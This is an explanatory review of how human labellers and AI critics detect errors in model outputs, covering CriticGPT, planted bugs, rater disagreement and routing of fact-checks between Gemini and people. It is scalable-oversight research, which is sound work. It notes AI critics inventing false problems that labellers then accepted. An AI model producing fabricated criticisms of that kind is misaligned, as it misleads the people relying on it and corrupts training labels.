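When two labellers disagree about whether a citation is invented, one of them is wrong, but when they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, both may be accurately reporting how people like them would take it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that developers should decide which kind of question they are asking before they try to reduce disagreement. When the answer depends on people's experience and beliefs, they recommend recording the range of answers instead of forcing a single one.

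They also give an example of how pursuing agreement for its own sake can go wrong. A study of television violence used such detailed rules that its labellers agreed closely with one another. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings designed to preserve disagreement between raters. According to *SimBench* (2025), which reuses part of the dataset, 173 people in the United States and India judged the last chatbot response in each of 990 conversations, and in many of these the user was trying to provoke the chatbot. Raters could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Each question received an average of 72 answers, whereas most preference datasets have one to three. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*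 (2024) describes the approach as treating differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias.

With this many answers, researchers can look for patterns that a majority vote would hide. Suppose 36 people in each country judge a response, and 24 of the 72 call it unsafe. The majority verdict is "safe", but the 24 could be divided in different ways:

| | United States: unsafe | India: unsafe | Likely interpretation |
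|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 12 of 36 | 12 of 36 | No sign of a national difference; could be error or differences within each country |
| Second response | 2 of 36 | 22 of 36 | Something about the response is a problem mainly for Indian raters |

Chance alone is very unlikely to produce the second pattern. The response might contain an insult that the Indian raters noticed but few Americans would recognise. If so, a developer who used the majority's answer as the reference label would count those 22 correct warnings as false alarms.

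When groups rate content differently, one group may be wrong. For example, people in one country may be more likely to believe a false claim about a vaccine, and so answer differently from everyone else. The overall question in DICES covers violence, unsafe advice, stereotypes and false claims together, but the dataset also has separate ratings for harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, which can help researchers tell such mistakes from other disagreements.

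Deciding whether advice is unsafe often involves both facts and values. Whether a certain combination of drugs can stop a person's breathing is a medical question, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss the combination with an adult who intends to take it anyway. A single "unsafe" label mixes the two questions. If a developer asks them separately, labellers with medical knowledge can settle the medical question, and a larger, more varied group can give its views on whether the chatbot should discuss the drugs.

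Asking the same people again would make that group's answers easier to interpret. Suppose 30 out of 100 people call a response unsafe, and the developer asks all 100 again a month later. If the same 30 call it unsafe again, they probably hold a stable view that the developer should take into account. If a largely different 30 call it unsafe, most of the disagreement comes from people who haven't made up their minds, and a clearer question or more context might reduce it.

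## Planted errors and AI critics

Repeated items can't reveal errors that a labeller overlooks every time. A developer can test for these by putting a known factual error into a response and checking whether the labeller notices it. Because the developer knows how many errors were planted, they can calculate the labeller's miss rate. A labeller who finds 28 out of 40, for example, has a miss rate of 30%. Developers can also use planted errors to test whether labellers miss fewer errors with help from a critic, an AI model that writes criticisms of a response for them to read. OpenAI has done this, first with summaries and then with code.

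### Misleading summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to imitate criticisms written by labellers. Other labellers then read summaries that answered a question about a long passage, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. These people deliberately made some of theirs misleading in ways that were hard to detect, and recorded what was wrong.

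Labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while labellers without help criticised 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6.

A longer list could mean that labellers accepted bad suggestions. To check this, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid and whether anyone had found the planted flaw.

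| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The gain of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But labellers with help still missed 55% of the planted flaws. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may explain some of the misses. Most of the model's criticisms were about information that a summary had left out, and labellers found only modestly more inaccuracies, so the 50% increase is not an increase in fabrications found.

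### Planting bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to programs ChatGPT had written for users. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

Most of the critic's training data came from a process OpenAI calls tampering. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's programs to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. The contractor was also supposed to run an existing AI critic on the program three times and confirm that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and the researchers.

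The same contractor then rated four criticisms of the altered program. Three came from models, and one was based on the contractor's own description of the bug. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable. A contractor rating criticisms of an ordinary program may not notice that they all overlook a serious bug, but one who has just planted a bug knows what to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which criticism was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

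### How contractors scored the criticisms

To test CriticGPT, contractors compared four criticisms of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. For each one, they answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it point out the known bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick (a trivial complaint)?
- Does it contain a fake problem, meaning a bug that isn't there?
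- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall?

Only the first question has a written answer, the description of the bug, which contractors could read. They agreed with one another more on this question than on the others. The second and fourth questions depend on what the contractors themselves notice. If a contractor overlooks a severe bug, a criticism that also overlooks it will seem complete.

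### Labellers alone, the critic alone and both together

The contractors who reviewed programs without help reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

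To test whether people and CriticGPT worked well together, the researchers gave contractors a review that CriticGPT had filled in. The contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. The programs under review had naturally occurring bugs that an earlier contractor had caught.

| Reviewer | How completely the review covered severe problems | Fake problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
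| Contractor alone | Least completely | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more completely | Many more |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as completely as CriticGPT alone | Fewer than CriticGPT alone, more than the contractor alone |

The contractors mostly helped by deleting false comments. They added comments less often, so the reviews they wrote with CriticGPT were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They also missed some false comments, since these joint reviews contained more false comments than the reviews contractors wrote alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that labellers sometimes made mistakes after reading about a bug the critic had invented.

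Other contractors preferred the team's reviews to an unaided contractor's about 60% of the time. They preferred the reviews CriticGPT wrote alone about 63% of the time, so there is little sign that adding a person improved the reviews overall.

### Finding more bugs means more false alarms

In one example, a user asked ChatGPT to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir_private". CriticGPT caught this security flaw. It also flagged the function for only reading files, although the user had asked for nothing more.

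A critic that makes more comments is more likely to include both the real flaw and a trivial or false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search. CriticGPT produced 28 possible reviews of a program, and the software chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages commented on

where k sets how much a longer review counts. In an invented example, a review with two comments scores 1.5 and one with five comments scores 0.9. If k is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the software picks the shorter review. If k is 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, and it picks the longer one. A developer can therefore change the balance without retraining the critic.

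The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best preference labels. Finding out would have meant collecting labels and training a model at each setting, which was too expensive. They also did not test whether any critic's help led to a better model. They warn that a critic could introduce its own errors into the labels, and that consistent errors could make RLHF worse.

### Beyond planted bugs

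McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critics, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" responses.

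The 6% is a share of the responses that contractors rechecked without a critic, while the 24% is a share of only those responses in which the critic had reported something. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of all responses, the confirmed problems would also come to 6% of the total. The comparison therefore doesn't show that labellers with a critic find more errors overall. It does suggest that a second labeller's time is better spent checking what the critic reports than checking responses at random, although some contractors may have believed a false criticism.

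The critic was less useful for difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed all its tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in these pairs either.

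### Newer critics

Two studies from 2025 give a mixed picture of whether newer critics help people. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers, gave people multiple-choice questions that were hard for them. At one stage, participants saw two AI answers before choosing their own. At the next, they also saw two AI critiques comparing those answers.

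| Questions and AI model | Participants' accuracy with AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger Qwen model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller Qwen model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, larger Qwen model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

The critiques raised accuracy in three settings and lowered it in one. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 64 answers. If so, each change was between one and five answers and could easily be chance.

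*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT's successor at OpenAI, which can search a whole codebase and run programs. The new critic commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the critic's accuracy.

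The new reviewer deliberately gives up some real bugs to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In this example, catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is right half the time saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. One that is right a fifth of the time loses a minute (12 − 5 − 8 = −1), so the critic should leave it out. A labeller looking for dangerous medical advice would probably want to see even the less reliable comment, because missing the advice could do far more harm than losing an hour.

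It is also unclear how many bugs the reviewer misses, because the test for this contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, as Trębacz and colleagues point out. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, has a similar gap. Its annotators reviewed only records of AI agents' work in which a judge had flagged an error, so they could measure false alarms but not errors that every judge missed.

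A critic may miss fewer errors if it is a different model from the one whose work it checks. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of AI labelling, got better results when one model criticised another's labels than when a model criticised its own. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in McAleese and colleagues' study started from the same trained model, so they may have failed to recognise some of the same errors.

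### What planted errors can measure

Unlike ordinary reference labels, planted errors don't depend on an annotator finding every error first. Researchers can also plant several kinds, such as invented references and wrong dates, and calculate a miss rate for each.

A labeller's miss rate is uncertain when it is estimated from only a few planted errors. A labeller who misses 12 of 40 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Planted errors also can't be used to measure false alarms, because that requires responses that careful checking has shown to be free of errors.

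The main difficulty is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The advice to practise "Floga" in Wu and Aji's study was presumably easier to spot than most fabrications. A changed date can leave a clue by contradicting the rest of the response, whereas a model's own invention usually fits the text around it.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors had more trouble with the planted bugs than with the natural ones in the comparison set, and that the planted bugs were more severe. But somebody had already caught every natural bug in that set, so the comparison doesn't show whether planted bugs are harder than the natural bugs that everyone has missed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

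A critic trained on planted errors can also learn their peculiarities. Before the researchers added the search for longer reviews, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs.

If planted errors are too easy, a developer will underestimate how many errors the data contains. A standard correction for imperfect labels is

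true share = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

where r is the share of flawed responses that labellers catch and f is the false-alarm rate. In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, each labeller flagged 3.9%, caught 40% of the fabrications and had a false-alarm rate of 2%. The formula gives 0.019 / 0.38 = 5%, which is correct. If labellers caught 60% of an easier planted set, the developer would calculate 0.019 / 0.58, or about 3.3%, and overlook a third of the fabrications.

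The false-alarm rate affects the estimate even more. If the developer thought this rate was 3% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to about 2.4%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which applies the same correction to content that breaks a platform's rules, also finds that false alarms distort the count more than misses do when violations are rare.

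Planting errors works for unsafe content only when there is a clear right answer. A developer could double a drug dose and see who notices, but borderline advice can't serve as a known error because careful people would disagree about it. Neither of OpenAI's two studies planted dangerous advice, so they don't show whether critics help labellers find it.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of searching luggage for knives. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for road hazards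 and signs of cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

A limited search found no experiment that tested this on people who label text. The effect could be weaker for them, because invented references are hard to spot even when they are common. But if the effect does apply, labellers will miss a larger share of fabrications as models improve and fabricate less often.

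Planted errors can give a misleading miss rate if they make fabrications much more common. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 responses contain a natural fabrication and the developer plants one in each of 200 others. The share of responses containing a fabrication rises from 5% to 25%, so labellers may be more alert than in ordinary work, and the measured miss rate would then be too low. Planting fewer errors over a longer period would reduce this problem.

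The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection of rare targets. That remedy, which gave people occasional bursts of images in which targets were common and told them whether they were right, also increased false alarms. A labelling project could try something similar with short practice rounds full of planted errors, but it would also have to count false alarms.

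More breaks might help if the problem is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's attention during searches with rare or common targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

If two labellers read the same responses independently, a developer can estimate how many natural errors both missed. George Pólya described the method for misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Edward Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to count events such as births and deaths.

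Suppose each labeller finds 20 fabrications and 8 of these are the same. The first labeller has found 8 of the second's 20, or 40%. If the first labeller also found 40% of all the fabrications, there must be 20 / 0.4 = 50. In general, if the labellers find a and b errors and share c of them, the estimates are

total errors ≈ ab / c

errors that both missed ≈ (a − c)(b − c) / c

In *Proofreading Mistakes*, Weisstein derives both formulas by assuming that the first labeller finds the same share of all errors as of the errors the second labeller found. This assumption fails if both labellers tend to miss the same errors. The table compares two pairs of labellers who read responses with 50 fabrications.

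| | Independent labellers | Labellers with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Each finds | 20 | 20 |
| Both find | 8 | 16 |
| At least one finds | 32 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 20 × 20 / 8 = 50 | 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 |
| Both miss, according to the estimate | 18 | 1 |
| Both actually miss | 18 | 26 |

The second pair might be labellers who never look up references. If 25 of the 50 fabrications are invented references, both labellers miss all of those. Each finds 80% of the other 25, which is 20, and they have 80% of those 20, or 16, in common. The resulting estimate of 25 is correct for the fabrications they were able to notice, but it leaves out the invented references. Together they find 24, so the estimate implies that only one fabrication remains in the data when 26 do.

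The estimate can also be too high. If one labeller mainly checks references and the other mainly checks dates, they might share only 4 of the 20 errors each found, and the estimate would be 100. If they share none, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Chance also matters with numbers this small, since sharing 5 errors instead of 8 would raise the estimate from 50 to 80. The developer must also confirm that each reported error is real and that errors counted as shared are the same error, not different ones in the same response.

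Showing both labellers the same AI critic breaks the assumption of independence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but did make them feel more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's.

Suppose a critic points out 25 of the 50 fabrications and both labellers accept all of its comments. If each labeller then finds 10 of the other 25, and 4 of those are found by both, each has found 35 in total and they have 29 in common. Together they have found 41, more than the 32 they found without help. But the formula gives 35 × 35 / 29, or about 42, so the developer would think only one fabrication was left when there were nine. To avoid this, the labellers could record what they find before they see the critic's comments.

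Planted errors can help detect blind spots that labellers share. If two labellers each miss 30 of 50 planted errors, and their misses are independent, they should have about 18 misses in common. If they both miss the same 26, they share blind spots, and the two-labeller estimate of natural errors is probably too low.

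## Checking facts with AI help: Google DeepMind's experiments

OpenAI's critics helped labellers find flaws in summaries and code. Google DeepMind studied AI help with checking factual claims, which labellers often can't judge without looking something up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining people with an AI fact-checker: dividing the sentences between them, and showing people parts of the AI's work.

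The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Labellers could read the whole answer but judged only one sentence of it. In the paper's example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the labeller checks whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. A sentence with several claims counted as accurate only if all of them were.

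The labellers came from Prolific, and Google DeepMind had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They took a short tutorial and a quiz, then looked claims up online. About five people judged each sentence. The researchers recruited people for 800 hours of work, or just under five minutes per judgement. Hosking and colleagues' labellers had spent less than three minutes on a pair of whole responses.

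The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims and searched the web for each one. It then picked out quotations, explained whether they supported the claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Software confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word.

Jain and colleagues took inspiration from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), whose checker, SAFE, also splits text into claims and looks them up. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own newer checker, which reads more of each source, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from AI-written research reports.

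On the Gemini sentences, individual labellers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI checker 87.7%. If five labellers with 75.1% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that labellers often misjudged the same sentences and that adding more labellers would help only a little.

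### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI checker was better than the labellers overall, but not on every kind of sentence. To find the sentences where people might do better, the researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 outputs per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the checker's answer and the share of outputs with that verdict as its confidence.

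Sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower went to people, and 280 of the 1,918 sentences did. For example, if 34 outputs remain for a sentence and 30 of them call it accurate, the confidence is 0.88 and the AI's verdict is kept. If only 20 call it accurate, the confidence is 0.59 and the sentence goes to people.

The table shows why this rule helps. The numbers of correct verdicts are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

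| Who judged | 1,638 sentences with confident AI | 280 sentences with doubtful AI | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker only | 1,513 (92.4%) | 169 (60.5%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| Majority of labellers only | 1,346 (82.2%) | 200 (71.3%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |
| AI where confident, labellers elsewhere | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| The same, but labellers see the AI's evidence | 1,513 | 237 (84.5%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

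The paper gives 91.3% for the last row, and the small difference comes from rounding. The same calculation works as a formula:

accuracy with routing = AI's overall accuracy + s × (h − a)

Here s is the share of sentences that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those sentences. For labellers without help, the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. With evidence it is 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5), or about 3.5. Routing works if people are more accurate than the AI on the sentences they receive, even if they aren't more accurate in general. People were more accurate here because their accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences.

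Routing also saves work, since people check only 15% of the sentences, but nobody checks the rest. Of the roughly 168 errors that remain in the last row of the table, about 125 are in these unchecked sentences, where the AI was confident. Even if people made no mistakes on the sentences they check, overall accuracy would rise to only 93.5%.

Some of those errors may be the kind Tan and colleagues found, which a model repeats every time it answers. A checker with web search can correct some false beliefs, but if it misreads the same source in all 50 runs, its confidence will be 1. A developer who uses routing would therefore want people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts too.

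Accuracy on new data would probably be slightly lower than 89.3%, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on these 1,918 sentences and then measured accuracy on the same sentences, as they acknowledge. The exact cut-off doesn't seem critical, though, because a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

The checker's output contains much more than a verdict, and the researchers tested which parts of it help a labeller. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the output. In a version the researchers called a debate, labellers saw two complete outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

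The next table covers five of the ten groups and only the 280 doubtful sentences. Its figures are for individual labellers, so they are lower than the majority-vote figures in the previous table.

| What labellers saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
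| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. It shows over-reliance, which means doing worse with AI help than without it when the AI is wrong. Out of 100 doubtful sentences, the AI's verdict was right on about 60. Seeing its reasoning and verdicts gave labellers about nine more correct answers on those 60 but six or seven fewer on the other 40, which cancelled most of the benefit. Quoted evidence gave them about five more correct answers on the 60 and no fewer on the 40.

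The labellers had several warnings that the AI could be wrong. The tutorial said that the assistant was still learning and made mistakes, its output appeared under the heading "Experimental AI-generated Fact-check", and a note beside any verdict said it could be incorrect. Some labellers also saw the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences. Those who saw the confidence along with the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on the AI.

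Reading only the evidence may work better because labellers have to reach their own conclusion. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the AI checks the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It reasons that 100 grams provide 58.8 mg, compared with a daily requirement of 40 mg, and concludes that the claim is accurate. But according to the first source in its evidence list, fresh strawberries generally contain 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams. The verdict is probably still right, since most of that range is a good share of 40 mg, but a labeller who read only the reasoning would not learn that the sources give different figures.

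Evidence can also be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The study classifies an output as right or wrong by its final verdict, but an output with a wrong verdict may still contain the quotation that settles the question.

The advantage of evidence over no help is only weakly established. It was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Evidence also did not help significantly more than most other kinds of help. The harm from reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong is much better established (p < 0.001).

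Showing labellers the AI's verdict can sometimes help. The 280 sentences were those on which the AI was least reliable. On sentences where it was more confident, some of the fuller kinds of help worked better than evidence alone. But the AI did better still on those sentences by itself, so there was little reason to involve a labeller. Similarly, contractors added little to the completeness of CriticGPT's reviews.

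### Bonuses and practice

Labellers might over-rely on AI help to save effort, in which case paying them for accuracy should make them do it less. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who made at least six judgements and got 80% of them right.

The bonus had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy went from 67.3% to 68.9% for labellers without help and from 73.3% to 72.4% for those with evidence, and both changes could easily be chance. Unaided labellers improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, which suggests they tried harder on difficult sentences. But labellers who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided ones when the AI was wrong. With a bonus for both groups, the advantage of evidence over no help shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

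Practice made a bigger difference. In a later round, unaided labellers who had become used to the task got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3%. The table again shows individual accuracy on those 280 sentences.

| What labellers saw | Earlier experiments | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | About 75.6% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No significant change from no help | 70.0% |

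The 75.6% is calculated from the accuracy the paper gives for routing. Practised labellers without help did about as well as the earlier group had done with evidence, and seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Seeing the AI's complete output, including verdicts and confidence scores, now made labellers significantly less accurate overall (p = 0.004), because they had more skill to lose by following an AI that was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Without the confidence scores, the drop was not significant.

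This improvement came from doing the task, not from a formal course. Selection may also explain part of it, because people who return to a fact-checking study are probably more interested in it or better at it than those who don't.

The two-point gap between 89.3% and 91.3% combines the effects of evidence, practice and slightly more votes per sentence (6.4 compared with 5.3). The labellers behind the 89.3% were new to the task. To collect enough judgements for a majority vote with evidence, which produced the 91.3%, the researchers opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before.

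The later round is a fairer comparison because both groups were practised. With the best cut-off for that round, 0.7, routing to unaided labellers gave 90.4% and routing to labellers with evidence gave 90.7%. So a developer with an experienced team might get nearly all the benefit from routing alone. Evidence seems more useful for new labellers, and a developer would have to test it again as those labellers improved. Jain and colleagues warn that help tested on one group may not work for another, or for the same people later.

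### From single sentences to red flags

Accuracy is not a miss rate. Jain and colleagues report how often verdicts were right, but they don't divide the errors into inaccurate sentences that passed and accurate sentences that someone flagged. This invented example has 1,000 sentences, of which 150 are inaccurate, and two checkers with the same accuracy as the AI in the study:

| | First checker | Second checker |
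|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate sentences passed | 90 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Accurate sentences flagged | 33 of 850 | 93 of 850 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 87.7% |

A developer looking for fabrications would much prefer the second checker. Routing could raise both accuracy and the miss rate if people corrected many false alarms but missed a few more fabrications than the AI did.

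The scoring rules also affect the results. A tied vote counted as "inaccurate", which would tend to lower the miss rate and raise the false-alarm rate. "Can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer, although it is more useful to a developer than a mistaken pass. Google's Gemini raters had to put the same kind of information in a note when they could no longer skip a question.

The procedure also may not reliably catch invented sources. The instructions define a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. A nonexistent medical trial could pass that test, because nobody publishes a denial that it took place. But labellers could also answer "Unsupported", which counted as inaccurate, so two careful people could give opposite verdicts on the same fabrication.

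A small error rate per sentence can become a large one per response. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of accurate sentences and its mistakes are independent. A response with 20 sentences, all accurate, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A developer who turned the sentence verdicts into one yes/no label per response would need people to recheck the flags, or would need to count only errors above a certain severity.

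The experiments did not involve preference comparisons. A labeller who knows that response A contains an invented trial may still prefer it, so better fact-checking removes only one of the three reasons a flawed response wins. Unsafe content needs a different test, because a true statement can still be dangerous.

The models are also old. A newer checker would probably make fewer mistakes, so crowdworkers would beat it on fewer sentences. Routing would still help if a developer could identify those sentences, but the developer might need more skilled labellers to judge them.

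### How far to trust the reference labels

All these results depend on the reference labels. Three people specially trained in fact-checking voted each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority vote became the label. The researchers reviewed some labels and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate.

Mistakes in the reference labels would limit how accurate a checker can appear. If 4% of the labels were wrong and those errors were unrelated to the checker's own, a checker that was right 95% of the time would score only about 91.4%. If labellers and the reference panel instead tended to believe the same false claims, labellers would appear more accurate than they are. That could favour people over the AI in the comparison, since both groups were human.

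Other fact-checking datasets contain enough wrong labels for this to matter. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 public test sets in which people had recorded whether a document supports a statement. Four AI models judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three AI judges reviewed its reasoning, and the researchers then read the 344 cases in which the reasoning passed that review.

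| What the researchers found | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The AI model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the checkers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. There are probably more wrong labels than the search found, because it could not catch mistakes that all four models shared with the original annotators.

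Many of the ambiguous cases depend on what the labeller happens to know. In one, a news report mentions "United" and the statement to check refers to the "Red Devils". A labeller who knows that this is a nickname for Manchester United will probably say that the report supports the statement, but an equally careful one who doesn't may disagree. Even after automatic filtering, two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples they reviewed, spending about four minutes on each.

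The definition of an error can matter more than how carefully it is applied. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compared two definitions of hallucination using 900 short answers to general-knowledge questions. The first covers anything in a response that the dataset's reference answer doesn't include, and the second covers only false or contradictory claims. If the question asks for the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris", a response that adds a true detail about the city is a hallucination only under the first definition, while one that adds a false founding date is a hallucination under both.

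The researchers gave both definitions to the same AI judges and compared the results with human labels based on the second. For GPT-5.4, the totals were:

| Definition in the instructions | False alarms (499 correct answers) | Misses (401 hallucinated answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the reference answer | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| False or contradictory | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |

The model and the answers were the same in both rows. A developer who used the first set of verdicts as reference labels would conclude that a careful labeller was missing hundreds of fabrications, when most of these supposed fabrications were true details that the reference answer left out.

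The human labels have errors too. The two annotators agreed on 271 of the 300 answers they both judged (kappa 0.81). If each answer has one correct label, at least one annotator was wrong on each of the other 29, so their average error rate was at least 4.8%. That is larger than the 3.6 points Jain and colleagues gained from routing and evidence together, although a vote of three trained people should be more reliable than one annotator. The annotators could also use AI fact-checking, though they could not base a label on it alone, so they may share some mistakes with the AI judges.

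"Unsupported" labels may be especially prone to error because they depend on a search that found nothing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two authors checked 300 automatic labels by judging the claims without seeing the labels. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from a method called VeriScore but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. For a second method, which relied on Wikipedia, the figures were 76% and 78%. The sample deliberately balanced different kinds of label, so these are not error rates for all claims. Most of the corrections in Seo and colleagues' data also changed "not supported" to "supported".

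### When specialists review the AI's objections

Hiring specialists does not guarantee good reference labels either. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published, and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. Four out of five of these tests contained a planted error, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. A cited source clearly supported the rest.

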